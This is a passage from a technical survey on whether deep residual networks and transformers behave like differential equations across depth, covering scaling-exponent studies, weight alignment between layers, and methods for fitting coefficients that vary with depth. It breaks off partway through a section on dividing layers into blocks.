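Suppose instead that f = w, so that the functions alternate too. The bound is then 1 at every depth. But the network moves back and forth between 0 and 1/N, while the equation's solution returns to 0 at each layer, so the two never differ by more than 1/N. The bound is much larger because it uses the largest difference between neighbours and does not account for cancellation. The equation may therefore still be accurate when neighbouring layers are dissimilar, although the bound no longer guarantees it.

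Opposing steps in neighbouring layers cancel only if they are small. If the layers multiply a single coordinate alternately by 1 + c and 1 − c, the average coefficient is 0, so an equation with averaged coefficients predicts no change. With N = 100 layers and c = 1/N = 0.01, the network multiplies its input by 0.995, which is close to the prediction. With c = 1/√N = 0.1, it multiplies the input by 0.605, and adding layers does not help because the product tends to e^(−1/2), or about 0.607. Whether a deep network approaches an ordinary differential equation or a stochastic one depends largely on whether the irregular part of the steps shrinks like 1/N or only like 1/√N.

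### Scaling exponents in trained networks

Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, trained networks of many different depths and measured how their weights changed with the number of layers. Each layer of their fully connected networks has the form

x_{l+1} = x_l + δ_l σ(A_l x_l + b_l),

where σ is the activation (the fixed nonlinear function) and δ_l a trainable scale factor. They fitted two exponents, with δ shrinking as N^(−α) and the smooth trend in A as N^(−β). The usual argument for a differential equation assumes α = 1, β = 0 and weights that vary smoothly with depth. None of their networks behaved this way.

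| Network | Exponents | Weights along depth | Limit as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh activation | α ≈ 0.7, β ≈ 0.2–0.3 | smooth | ordinary equation, linear in the state |
| Fully connected, ReLU activation | 0.8–0.9 for the product of δ and A | trend plus a rough part | stochastic equation, if a smooth function replaces ReLU |
| Convolutional, on small images (CIFAR-10) | α ≈ 0.1, β ≈ 0 | a few weights stay large | neither |

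Cohen and colleagues tested whether weights change smoothly from layer to layer by taking the largest difference between adjacent layers' weights and multiplying it by N^β to offset the general shrinking. In networks using tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, this scaled difference fell roughly as 1/√N. In networks using ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and so has a corner, it grew with depth, and the running sum of the weights looked like a random walk.

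The ordinary equation in the first row is dx/ds = A(s) x + b(s). It is linear in the state because the inputs to the activation shrink as the network gets deeper, and tanh is nearly linear near zero. Fitting such a network would require only constants and coordinates in the library, but the coefficients of these terms would have to vary with depth. The theorem behind this limit requires α and β to be positive and sum to 1. The stochastic limit arises when α = 0, β is at least 1 and the weights have a random-walk part. ReLU networks are close to this case because one can move the scale factor inside the activation, but the proofs cover only smooth activations.

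The rough part of the weights can affect what the network computes. When Cohen and colleagues deleted it and kept only the trend, the loss of the ReLU network rose about tenfold, while that of the tanh network stayed the same. Smoothing a network's coefficients can therefore remove part of what training produced.

*Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (Cont, Rossier and Xu, 2023) later showed that the exponents depend on the training settings. In tanh networks, α ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across learning rates and batch sizes, mostly because of the learning rate, while α + β stayed between 0.89 and 1.02. The paper also proved that the limit is still the linear ordinary differential equation when the weights contain a random-walk part, provided α and β are positive and add up to 1. The factor N^(−α) then shrinks the random part enough for it to average out.

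These measurements are a historical starting point more than a description of current models, because the fully connected networks had only 10 or 25 coordinates and none of the networks used normalisation. They do show that the architecture and training settings can determine which kind of limit applies, so one has to test each network to find out.

### What a stochastic limit means for fitted coefficients

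In a stochastic limit, the coefficients behave like the increments of a random walk along depth. An example is a network of 100 layers that act on one coordinate x, each with the step c(l) x, where c(l) is 0.01 plus a random number of typical size 0.1. In a plot of c(l), the scatter is ten times as large as the trend and hides it. But over the whole network the trend adds up to 1, and the random numbers partly cancel, typically leaving a sum of about 1 in size, so both parts matter equally for the output. A plot of the running sum of the coefficients shows this, and Cohen and colleagues used running sums to separate trend from noise.

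The weights are random but the same for every input, so a per-layer regression with enough inputs still recovers each c(l), including its random part. The noise terms of Sarfati and colleagues and of Quemy instead vary from token to token. Drawing separate noise for each token would be a mistake here, because two tokens with nearly equal states would drift apart in the simulation but stay together in the network.

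A fit whose coefficients vary smoothly with depth can leave errors because the smooth curve misses part of a layer's own rule or because of context. Comparing the errors of different texts at the same layer can help distinguish these causes. If the curve has missed part of the rule, tokens with similar states will have similar errors, whatever text they come from. Errors due to context will mostly average out across texts.

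Smoothing also introduces a systematic error. In the alternating example with c = 0.1, the average coefficient was 0 but the state shrank to 0.605 of its initial value. A smooth equation would need a coefficient of about −0.005 per layer, which is minus half the average of c², to reproduce this shrinkage. The stochastic equations of Cohen and colleagues contain a related correction from the curvature of the activation. Both corrections depend on how far the fitted coefficients scatter around a smooth curve, so they cannot be calculated from the curve alone.

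### When training keeps the layers similar

Sander and colleagues proved for linear networks that the weights of adjacent layers stay within a distance of order 1/N throughout training if they start within such a distance and the initial loss is small. This is because adjacent layers with similar weights and states receive similar gradients, so training changes them in nearly the same way.

Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs*, extended this to nonlinear networks under the following conditions:

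- the update carries the factor 1/N;
- the initial weights vary smoothly with depth, or all layers start with the same weights;
- the activation is smooth;
- training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small learning rates, with a cap on the size of the gradients.

Adjacent weight matrices then differ by at most K/N after any fixed training time, where K does not depend on N. K grows exponentially with training time, but the actual differences grew much more slowly in the paper's experiments on artificial data. If the width is at least proportional to the number of training examples and the targets are small enough, the result holds without the cap, however long training runs.

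They then trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, starting either from the same weights in every layer (a tied start) or from independent random weights. Sander and colleagues had also used a tied start before untying the weights. GELU is a smooth approximation of ReLU, and "identity" means no activation.

| Activation | Start | Test accuracy | Smooth weights after training |
|---|---|---|---|
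| Identity | tied | 59.8% | yes |
| Identity | independent | 59.6% | no |
| GELU | tied | 79.9% | yes |
| GELU | independent | 85.7% | no |
| ReLU | tied | 88.1% | no |
| ReLU | independent | 88.4% | no |

The networks with smooth weights were not the most accurate. With GELU, the smooth version was almost six percentage points less accurate, and with ReLU, even starting from tied weights did not produce smooth ones. Marion and colleagues judged smoothness by eye from plots of randomly chosen weights, so the last column is a rough judgement.

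Most language models start from independent random weights, so this theorem doesn't cover them. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (Chizat, 2025) shows that a network with such a start still approaches an ordinary differential equation as it gets deeper, if each layer sums over M units (neurons or attention heads) and multiplies the sum by 1/(NM). In a 1,000-layer network, the state hardly changes over 100 layers, so their combined effect is close to 100 times the average step, just as the steps of 1 and −1 cancelled above. The right-hand side of the limiting equation is this average over the distribution of weights at each depth, and the distribution changes smoothly with depth even though the individual weights don't.

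For a network with N layers of M units each, after a fixed number of training steps, the gap between network and equation is at most of order 1/N + 1/√(NM). The first term is Euler's error, and the second comes from averaging over finitely many random units. In experiments with 100 steps of gradient descent, Chizat found errors close to 0.15/N + 0.22/√(NM). For 100 layers with one unit each, that is 0.0015 + 0.022, so nearly all of the error comes from random differences between layers. If the factor multiplying the units' outputs is as large as 1/√(NM), the bound no longer shrinks with depth. This is how independent initial weights can lead to either a stochastic or an ordinary differential equation, depending on the scaling.

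*Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (Gibson and Reisinger, 2026) proves a similar result for transformers trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. These transformers have only attention layers, with no normalisation and no mask to stop tokens from attending to later ones, and their updates are multiplied by 1/N. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) derives convergence rates for residual networks with two-layer blocks. Standard language models do not satisfy these assumptions, so the theorems make an averaged equation plausible for them but do not prove that one holds.

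Fitted coefficients are worth examining both layer by layer and averaged over runs of layers. Coefficients that jump from layer to layer may still have smooth averages over runs of, say, four layers. If an equation with those averages predicts the change across each run on held-out texts, it describes the path at that coarser resolution, but not the individual layers.

### Aligned weight matrices

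More recently, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) examine the weights themselves in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, comparing the leading singular vectors of adjacent layers' matrices. A matrix's leading right singular vector is the input direction it stretches most, and its leading left singular vector is the corresponding output direction. They average the absolute cosine between neighbouring layers' leading vectors, so a value of 1 means that the directions coincide.

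In 16-layer networks with 256 coordinates, trained to classify handwritten digits, the average alignment on the input side was 0.96 with residual connections and ReLU. It was 0.26 without the ReLU and 0.36 without the residual connections. Random directions would give 0.05.

Jeong and colleagues explain the role of the residual connections much as Sander and colleagues do. Adjacent layers receive similar gradients, whose leading directions already had an alignment of 0.95 before the first weight update. The activation keeps the layers' own leading directions from drifting apart during training, as they do in a purely linear network. There, one can change the coordinates between two layers and undo the change in the next layer without affecting the output, so the loss does not penalize such changes. When Jeong and colleagues removed the part of each update that made these changes in a linear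 network, the layers' alignment stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 over a period in which it otherwise fell to 0.16.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers, the alignment depends on the type of matrix. Attention's query, key and value matrices and the feed-forward network's gate and up matrices take the residual stream as input. Attention's output matrix and the feed-forward network's down matrix produce what each component adds to the stream.

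| Matrix | Side compared | Average alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Query | input | 0.82 |
| Key | input | 0.77 |
| Value | input | 0.13 |
| Gate | input | 0.80 |
| Up | input | 0.61 |
| Output | output | 0.89 |
| Down | output | 0.70 |

The random level is 0.0125. The value matrices are the exception, and Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a nonlinear function acting on their output. Adding such a function in a small transformer raised their alignment from 0.20 to 0.33 on the input side and from 0.04 to 0.47 on the output side. Low alignment of the value matrices need not make the steps irregular, since value vectors reach the residual stream only through the output matrix. The product of the two matrices has an output-side alignment of 0.80. Four of five further models have the same pattern. In the fifth, Gemma-3-12B, the output and down matrices have little structure of this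 kind.

Aligned leading directions are much weaker evidence than layers that change smoothly as functions:

- They cover one direction out of many. In the digit network with ReLU, the second singular direction had an alignment of only about 0.2, and the average over all directions, weighted by their squared singular values, was 0.25.
- They ignore sign and strength. If one linear layer has the matrix B and the next has −B, the alignment is perfect while the steps are opposite.
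- One side can align without the other. With tanh, the digit network had an alignment of 0.85 on the input side and 0.06, close to random, on the output side. Neighbouring layers then respond most to similar directions but push the state in unrelated ones.

The alignment also does not improve with depth as smoothness requires. Jeong and colleagues trained the ReLU network with 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and found alignments of 0.82, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.95. For unit vectors with an average cosine c, the root-mean-square distance is √(2 − 2c), which gives 0.60, 0.38, 0.29 and 0.31. If the directions were samples of one smooth curve, the distance would roughly halve with each doubling of depth and end near 0.07, but it levels off near 0.3. In Llama-3.1-8B, even the output matrices' alignment of 0.89 corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees between neighbouring layers.

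### Checking a particular network

A similarity check should compare the steps that neighbouring layers take from the same states, using either the layers themselves or their fitted rules. Dividing the difference by the typical step length gives the fraction r from the error bound.

If versions of the network with different depths are available, one can plot r against N on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means the layers behave like samples of a smooth function, a slope of about −½ means the function is rougher but still continuous, and a slope of 0 means adding layers doesn't make neighbours more alike. Cohen et al. and Marion et al. applied this kind of test to weights, but it works equally well on steps. The versions should differ only in depth. Published model families usually vary in width as well, so a trend across them is harder to interpret.

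With only one network, compare the real order of the layers with shuffled orders. There is no need to run a shuffled network, because it is enough to reorder the list of layers:

1. Calculate the average squared difference between the steps of adjacent layers.
2. Calculate the same average over all pairs of layers, which is what shuffling gives on average.
3. For fitted coefficients, subtract the squared difference due to sampling error from both averages. Fits to two halves of the texts supply it, as in the previous section.
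4. Divide the first average by the second.

A ratio near 1 means that neighbours are no more alike than any other two layers. For a single coefficient, simple patterns give these values:

| Pattern along depth | Ratio, 8 layers | Ratio, 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| One jump in the middle | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Random walk | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Unrelated values | 1 | 1 |
| Alternation between two values | 1.75 | 1.94 |

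A single jump between layers also produces a low ratio, so one should look at each adjacent difference individually. In a smooth network they are all small, whereas one large difference among many small ones suggests two blocks of layers, each with its own rule. Comparing layers far apart also means giving them states unlike those they normally receive, which can inflate the average difference over all pairs and make the network look smoother than it is. It is safer to shuffle within windows of about eight layers and to leave out the first few layers and the last one, because their steps are large.

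Similarity between neighbouring layers is not enough if the steps are large, because even identical layers can then make jumps that no differential equation reproduces. The term (∂φ/∂x) φ in the bound accounts for the effect of large steps. One can test whether the steps are too large by solving the fitted equation between two layers and comparing the result with a single Euler step.

If any of these checks fails, one can still use the discrete map with separate coefficients for each layer, which requires neither small steps nor similar neighbouring layers. However, this map defines no states between layers, and its coefficients cannot be rescaled to a network of a different depth. If only the middle layers pass, one can use a differential equation for them and the discrete map for the first and last few layers.

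## Fitting coefficients that vary smoothly with depth

If neighbouring layers have similar rules, fitting each layer separately wastes information and leaves the rule between layers undefined. A smooth fit describes each coefficient as a curve over depth with a few adjustable numbers. Engineers have developed several methods for doing this in physical systems whose parameters drift. Most of these methods can be applied to networks, but a network provides far more paths than a physical experiment, with far fewer points along each.

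### Multiplying the library by functions of depth

Choose K functions of depth, B₁(s), …, B_K(s), and write the coefficient of library term θ_j as

ξ_j(s) = c_j1 B₁(s) + … + c_jK B_K(s).

For a layer at depth s_l, the predicted step of one coordinate is then

step ≈ Σ_j Σ_k c_jk B_k(s_l) θ_j(x(l)).

The unknown numbers c_jk enter linearly, so one regression finds them all:

1. Evaluate every library term at every recorded state, as for a pooled fit.
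2. Multiply each of these values by each of the K functions, evaluated at the depth of the layer that received the state. Every library term now has K columns.
3. Stack the rows from all layers and regress each coordinate's steps on these columns.

He, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Group projected Subspace Pursuit for Identification of variable coefficient differential equations (GP-IDENT)*, use this construction for equations whose coefficients vary in both space and time. For the 16-coordinate quadratic fit to Pythia-160M, four functions of depth give 4 × 153 × 16 = 9,792 coefficients, four times as many as one rule for all layers and a third as many as separate rules for the 12 transitions. The method reduces to the pooled fit when the only function is a constant, and reproduces the per-layer fit exactly when there are as many independent functions as layers.

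The powers 1, s, s² and s³ are the simplest choice, but over 12 evenly spaced layers s² and s³ have a correlation of 0.99, so the regression estimates their separate coefficients poorly. Legendre polynomials describe the same curves with nearly uncorrelated functions. He and colleagues use B-splines, which are bumps that each cover a short range of depth and add up to 1 everywhere. The simplest useful B-splines are triangles. Each equals 1 at its own depth, called a knot, and falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring knots. The numbers c_jk are the coefficient's values at the knots. If a coefficient is 0.3 at one knot and 0.1 at the next, it is 0.2 halfway between them.

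Splines also limit the effect of an unusual layer. A last layer with very large steps distorts a polynomial fit across the whole network, but a spline fit only near the end. Giving such a layer its own coefficients and fitting the curve to the other layers works even better.

The regression amounts to fitting curves to the per-layer coefficients Ξ(l). The earlier formula for the training error of a pooled rule also holds for any set of curves C(s), with C(s_l) in place of the pooled coefficients. A deviation from a layer's own coefficients therefore adds to the error only to the extent that it changes the predicted steps. Fitting a line to a plot of the coefficients by eye or by unweighted regression does not account for this and can give a worse equation. With the formula, one can also store Ξ(l) and Θ(l)ᵀΘ(l) for each layer and then try any set of depth functions without returning to the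 recorded states.

In one test, He and colleagues recovered the two coefficients of a viscous Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid motion, from a grid of 256 positions and 256 times. They used four functions of space and seven of time. When they added 2% noise, the estimated diffusion coefficient became inaccurate near the end of the recording, where the solution was almost flat. Where a term hardly varies, the fitted curve depends mostly on the neighbouring times or, in a network, the neighbouring layers.

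### Keeping or dropping a term at all depths

Sparse regression removes small coefficients, which can make a gradual change look abrupt when each layer is fitted separately. If a coefficient rises slowly from 0.04 to 0.06 and the threshold is 0.05, the term will be missing from the early layers and present in the late ones, as though the network had switched to a new rule.

Group sparsity avoids this by treating all the coefficients of one term as a unit. Rudy, Alla and colleagues (2018), in *Data-driven identification of parametric partial differential equations*, fit a separate set of coefficients at each time step but require the same terms to be active throughout. Their algorithm has four steps:

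1. Rescale the columns to unit length, so that large and small terms are comparable.
2. Fit all time steps by ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients.
3. For each term, compute the length of the vector made up of its coefficients at all times. Delete the terms for which this length is below a threshold, refit, and repeat.
4. Refit the surviving terms by plain least squares.

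They compared this with the group LASSO, which adds λ Σ_j ‖ξ_j‖ to the squared error, where ξ_j is the vector of term j's coefficients at all times. On a Burgers' equation with one coefficient that oscillated by 25%, their algorithm found the two correct terms, with and without 1% noise, while the group LASSO added several wrong ones. Both methods found the right terms for a fluid flowing past a cylinder, where a parameter jumped halfway through the recording. They could handle the jump because group sparsity only requires each term to be kept or dropped at all times together, and its coefficients need not vary smoothly. To get smooth coefficients as well, He and colleagues group the K columns that each term has in the previous method.

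It is reasonable to assume that a physical system keeps the same terms while their strengths change. This assumption may not hold in an untied network, and group sparsity can hide its failure. A coefficient that is 0.3 in one layer and 0 in the other eleven has a root-mean-square value of 0.087, while a coefficient that is 0.1 in every layer has a value of 0.1. A threshold between these values deletes the first term, even though its coefficient is three times as large as the second's in one layer, so one should check the errors at each layer after thresholding.

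Coefficient size can also mislead when a term has several similar columns, because large positive and negative coefficients may cancel. He et al. therefore rank each group of columns by its contribution to the prediction. They try every number of terms from 1 to 15 and choose the smallest number for which adding five more would barely reduce the error.

Rudy and colleagues choose the threshold with a variant of the Akaike criterion that penalizes each active term once, however many time steps it covers. The criterion is suitable for deciding which terms belong in the equation, but it cannot show whether a coefficient needs to vary, since 256 different values add the same penalty as one constant. *Bayesian data-driven discovery of partial differential equations with variable coefficients* (2021) adds error bars to the coefficient curves, which help show whether an apparent trend exceeds the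 uncertainty.

### Sliding windows

Another approach is to fit an equation with constant coefficients to a short window of time, then move the window forward and fit again. Li, Kaiser and colleagues (2018) did this in *Discovering time-varying aeroelastic models of a long-span suspension bridge from field measurements*, using 31 episodes in which wind made a suspension bridge vibrate. Each window lasted 50 seconds and started 25 seconds after the previous one. The library contained 23 products of powers of vibration amplitude and wind speed, measured at three places on the bridge.

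The equation changed considerably during an episode. In the episode that Li and colleagues describe in detail, higher powers of the amplitude appeared in the equation as the vibration built up over the first 600 seconds. Lower powers returned after about 1,000 seconds, when the wind speed left the critical range at two of the sensors. Li and colleagues used these powers to distinguish four regimes. Starting from the measured initial state and wind, the sequence of fitted equations reproduced the whole episode almost perfectly. With the coefficients frozen at their 600-second values, the forecast stayed good for about 100 seconds.

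A 50-second window covers less than 5% of such an episode. In a 12-layer network, a window of four layers covers a third of the depth. Suppose a coefficient is 0 in the first six layers and 1 in the last six, and that the states are equally spread at all layers. Moving the window one layer at a time gives

0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1, 1.

The sudden change now looks gradual. If the windows overlap by half, the result is 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, which seems to show a separate regime in the middle of the network, even though no layer has a coefficient of 0.5.

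Each layer supplies enough data for its own fit, so the window can be one layer wide, which avoids blurring the boundaries between layers. Wider windows make sense only if inputs are scarce or the goal is an average over several layers.

### Generating the coefficients with a neural network

Voina, Brunton and Kutz (2024), in *Deep Generative Modeling for Identification of Noisy, Non-Stationary Dynamical Systems*, use a neural network to learn the shape of the coefficient curves. Their method, dynamic SINDy, passes the recorded path to a variational autoencoder, which outputs a value for every coefficient at every time and can generate many random variants of these values. Multiplying the values by the library terms gives a predicted rate of change, and training reduces the difference between this and the measured rate. Training also penalises nonzero coefficients and large total changes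 in a coefficient over time. The second penalty permits sudden switches, because a jump from 0 to 1 has the same total change as a slow rise between the same values.

The first tests used an oscillator,

dx/dt = A(t) y, dy/dt = B(t) x,

with coefficients that switched, followed sine waves or combined several frequencies. The generated curves generally matched the true ones. The errors grew where the oscillator came close to rest, since many different coefficients then give nearly the same motion. Voina and colleagues also varied each of the three parameters of the chaotic Lorenz system and recovered them. By generating many variants, they obtained an uncertainty for each coefficient, which rose with the noise in the data.

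The method assumes that all recorded paths share the same coefficient curves, which is true of a network. But the autoencoder and its penalties supply information that a single recording lacks, and least squares works without them when there are many inputs per layer.

Another of their experiments matters more for depth equations. In the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, the prey population x follows

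dx/dt = αx − βxy,

where y is the number of predators and α and β are constants. Given only x, dynamic SINDy found dx/dt = c(t) x, with a coefficient c(t) that followed α − βy up to scale. The rule of the full system never changed. The varying coefficient was a missing state variable.

A coordinate left out of a depth equation can have the same effect if it grows with depth and multiplies a coordinate that the equation includes. One can test for this by adding candidate coordinates to the fit and seeing whether the drift disappears. But a coordinate that merely tracks depth would also remove the drift, so one also needs to run the earlier test of giving one layer another layer's states.

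### Choosing the number of depth functions

Testing on new inputs, the usual way to choose a model's size, only partly settles how many depth functions to use. With enough inputs, the error on new texts keeps falling until there are as many functions as layers, because each added function lets the curves follow the individual layers more closely. The test therefore leads to the per-layer fit, whether or not the coefficients are smooth. Rudy and colleagues validated their equations this way, holding back 20% of the data within each time step but never a whole step.

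A smooth curve also makes a prediction about layers that the fit has not used. To test it, leave out layers as well as inputs:

1. Set aside some whole texts.
2. Leave out one layer and fit the curves to the remaining layers, using only the training texts.
3. Read the left-out layer's coefficients off the curves, and predict its steps on the texts set aside.
4. Repeat for every layer except the first and last, and for each number of functions K. Choose the smallest K whose error is close to the lowest.

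Two comparisons help to judge the error at the left-out layer. Fitting that layer directly gives the lowest error the library can reach there. Reusing the previous layer's coefficients gives the error that the smooth curve should improve on. For splines, the knots must be far enough apart that every basis function still covers at least one layer when another is left out.

If the coefficients of 12 layers are unrelated numbers with variance 1, a cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers, still explains 27% of their variance by chance (3/11). With 36 layers, this falls to 9%. This overfitting shows up when each layer is left out in turn and its coefficient is predicted from the others. Over the interior layers, the cubic's squared error averages 1.33, compared with 1.09 for a constant. For the first or last layer, the cubic's squared error is 4.1 because it has to extrapolate, so step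 4 excludes those two layers.

More inputs cannot replace more layers when estimating how much the coefficients scatter around a curve. More inputs determine each layer's coefficients more precisely, but 12 layers still give only 12 points per curve. Fitting a curve with four adjustable parameters leaves eight independent deviations. If the deviations are normally distributed, an estimate of their variance has a relative standard error of √(2/8), or 50%, whether the inputs contain ten thousand tokens or ten million. With 36 layers, it is 25%. The many terms in the library help less than their number suggests, because an unusual layer can shift all its coefficients at once.

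A smooth curve can always be drawn through the coefficients of a finite number of layers. Even coefficients that alternate between 1 and −1 lie exactly on the curve cos(πl). The claim that coefficients vary smoothly with depth is therefore meaningful only if it limits how fast the curve may change, for example by allowing at most one depth function for every three or four layers. He and colleagues had about 37 time steps for each of their seven functions of time, while fitting four depth functions to a 12-layer network leaves three layers for each.

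### A linear equation whose axes turn

Sarfati and colleagues' linear equation for the last token's state in GPT-2 medium, from layer t to layer t+τ, is

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ).

R(t) contains the principal axes of the cloud of states at layer t, Λ contains the ratios of the cloud's widths, and w is the noise. All three depend on depth. Sarfati and colleagues found that the leading axes turn only slightly from one layer to the next and that the widths increase steadily, so they treated depth as continuous.

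If Σ(t) is the diagonal matrix of widths, so that Λ(t,τ) = Σ(t+τ) Σ(t)⁻¹, then letting τ go to zero gives the predictable part of the motion:

dx/dt = [R′(t) R(t)ᵀ + R(t) Σ′(t) Σ(t)⁻¹ R(t)ᵀ] x.

The first part rotates the state along with the axes, and the second stretches it. The equation is linear in x, and it is non-autonomous because both parts change with t.

The "few parameters" in the paper's abstract are few only relative to the model's 355 million weights. One rotation of 1,024 coordinates takes 523,776 numbers, and the axes of all 24 layers take 12.6 million, which is 3.5% as many as the weights. Sarfati and colleagues tested how many axes the network's output depends on. Keeping only the leading 256 at each layer changed the predicted word probabilities about a tenth as much as replacing the input with an unrelated one. Only the noise can be described compactly across depth. Its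 variance grows by a fixed percentage per layer, so two numbers are enough for the whole network.

Artificial jumps in the table of axes should be removed before fitting smooth curves to it. The sign of a principal axis is arbitrary, so it can flip between layers, and two axes swap places in the list when their widths cross. Both changes look like large rotations even though the cloud has hardly moved. Averaging the entries of two rotation matrices introduces another error. For example, the average of the matrices for no rotation and a quarter-turn rotates the state by 45 degrees but shrinks it to 71% of its length. This shrinkage is negligible for the small turns between neighbouring layers, but not for knots that are far apart.

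Another limitation is that R and Λ are computed from the clouds, not from a regression of each token's step. If a layer rotated a circular cloud by 90 degrees, every token would move but the cloud would look the same. R and Λ would not include the rotation, and it would end up in the noise term, whereas a per-layer regression would detect it. It is therefore safer to use the clouds to choose coordinates and the steps to estimate the coefficients.

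### Networks with smooth weights by design

Some networks use depth functions for the weights themselves. Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful ODE-Nets using Basis Function Expansions*, write the weights at depth t as

w(t) = φ₁(t) w₁ + … + φ_K(t) w_K,

where φ₁, …, φ_K are fixed functions and training adjusts w₁, …, w_K. If each function equals 1 on one of K equal stretches of depth and 0 elsewhere, and the solver takes one Euler step per stretch, this is an ordinary residual network with K untied layers. With triangular functions, the weights change continuously.

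After training, one can replace the weight curves with the closest ones that use fewer functions. Queiruga and colleagues halved the number of parameters this way, without retraining, and lost little accuracy. Their best networks reached 94.4% on the image-classification test CIFAR-10 and 79.9% on CIFAR-100. Compression reduced accuracy less when the networks had been trained with a fourth-order solver instead of Euler's method. Queiruga and colleagues explain this by proving that higher-order solvers implicitly favour equations whose right-hand side changes slowly.

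The same compression would usually fail on the weights of a standard untied network. Reordering the neurons inside a layer changes its weight matrices but not what it computes, and training doesn't force corresponding neurons in different layers into the same order. Fitting curves to the coefficients of the steps avoids this problem, as it does for Sander and colleagues' alternating weights.

In *Time Dependence in Non-Autonomous Neural ODEs*, Davis, Choromanski and colleagues compare several kinds of depth function on the same two image tests. The "order" of a depth function is its number of constant pieces or, for a sum of sines and cosines, its highest frequency.

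| Weights along depth | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Parameter memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same at every depth | 83.0% | 50.3% | 0.28 MB |
| The same, with depth as an extra input | 83.2% | 60.7% | 0.28 MB |
| Piecewise constant, order 10 | 84.4% | 51.7% | 2.8 MB |
| Sines and cosines, order 10 | 90.1% | 66.5% | 5.6 MB |
| Piecewise constant, order 100 | 93.2% | 64.1% | 28 MB |

Davis and colleagues conclude that smoothness helps when there are fewer functions than layers. The comparison at order 10 supports this only partly, because a sum of sines and cosines of order 10 has about twice as many parameters as ten constant pieces. With 100 pieces, coefficients that change abruptly gave the best result on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, supplying depth as an input raised accuracy by ten percentage points with almost no overhead, so even a very restricted dependence on depth can matter.

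They also tried polynomials, but training collapsed with fourth-order ones. High powers can change quickly with depth, which makes some layers' weights very large or very small. A regression on recorded states avoids this collapse because it finds the best coefficients in one calculation, but the fitted polynomials can still swing widely near the first and last layers.

### Transformers that generate their weights from depth

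The largest networks of this kind in language modelling are those of Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural ODE Transformers*. In their model, DiffEqFormer, attention and the feed-forward network act on the same state, and the sum of their outputs is the rate of change. One Euler step then corresponds to one layer. All the weights come from the continuous layer index t:

1. Compute a list of sines and cosines of t.
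2. Pass the list through a small two-layer neural network, which returns a vector m(t).
3. Multiply m(t) by a large trained matrix and arrange the result as the weight matrix W(t).

The last step is linear, so apart from a possible constant term

W(t) = m₁(t) P₁ + … + m_K(t) P_K,

where P₁, …, P_K are trained matrices that do not depend on depth. This is again a sum over depth functions, except that training also determines the functions.

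Tong and colleagues compared DiffEqFormer's perplexity on OpenWebText, a collection of web text, with that of standard transformers of the same width and number of layers. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Configuration | Layers | Standard transformer | DiffEqFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-small | 12 | 22.60 | 22.06 |
| GPT-medium | 24 | 17.85 | 17.67 |
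| GPT-large | 36 | 15.64 | 15.43 |
| Llama-1B | 16 | 10.17 | 9.68 |

On the smaller WikiText-103, the small DiffEqFormer had a perplexity of 22.84, practically the same as the standard model's 22.87. A version with shared weights did much worse, at 36.27.

These results show that a transformer can work well with weights that come from a continuous function of depth, but not that it needs fewer parameters. The medium DiffEqFormer has 1.86 billion parameters with K = 144, compared with 345 million for GPT-medium. It also has far more depth functions than its 24 layers, so the sum could in principle produce any set of 24 weight matrices. Any smoothness in the weights must therefore come from the small network that generates m(t) and from training. The advantage over GPT-large also depends on an optimiser setting. DiffEqFormer's perplexity was 15.89 at the usual value and 15.43 at a lower one.

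Because the weights are defined at every depth, the number of layers can change after training. Tong and colleagues trained a model with 18 steps, then fine-tuned versions with 9, 12, 18 and 24 steps on a different collection of text. With a fine-tuning method that adjusts few parameters, the versions with 12 or more steps did better than a standard 24-layer model. This suggests that the generated weights are useful at depths not used in training. But fine-tuning can repair a poor starting point, so measuring the 24-step version before fine-tuning would be a stricter test, similar to testing a fitted equation on layers left out of the fit.

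Tong and colleagues then examined how attention changes with depth in the trained model by computing the eigenvalues of two matrix products. The query–key product determines which tokens a token attends to, and larger eigenvalues make attention more selective. The output–value product determines what the token receives from them. Both sets of eigenvalues grew with depth and peaked near the last layers.

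They contrast this with a theory by Geshkovski and colleagues, which assumes that all layers share the same weights and predicts that the tokens gather into a few clusters as depth increases. In a simulation of attention alone, with 40 tokens in three dimensions and 200 layers, constant weights produced clusters, but weights that grew faster than linearly with depth generally did not.

This is good evidence that the clustering result depends on its assumption of constant weights, but weaker evidence that growth itself prevents clusters. The simulation's growing weights all rose from zero to the level of the constant ones, so they were smaller at every depth before the last. For growth with the fourth power of depth, the strength of the value matrices, summed over all layers, was a fifth of that in the constant case. The tokens may have stayed apart partly because attention had less total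 effect on them. Repeating the simulation with equal totals would separate the two explanations.

The growth may also be specific to DiffEqFormer. Tong and colleagues computed the same eigenvalues for standard transformers trained on the same text and found no clear pattern along depth. DiffEqFormer's eigenvalues change gradually because its weights are defined as continuous functions of t.

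## Dividing the layers into a few blocks with one rule each

A network's coefficients may stay nearly constant over a run of layers and then change abruptly. In that case, a few blocks with one rule each describe the network better than smooth curves do, but the fit must also find the block boundaries. In one image model, three shared layers can replace twelve with little loss of accuracy at classifying objects. Language models also go through stages, but it is much less clear whether the layers within a stage share a rule.

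### Finding the boundaries

Number the layers from 1 to N, and let Y(l) contain the steps that layer l makes, one row per input. If layers i to j share one rule, the smallest squared error they can have is

E(i, j) = min_Ξ Σ_{l=i}^{j} ‖Y(l) − Θ(l) Ξ‖².

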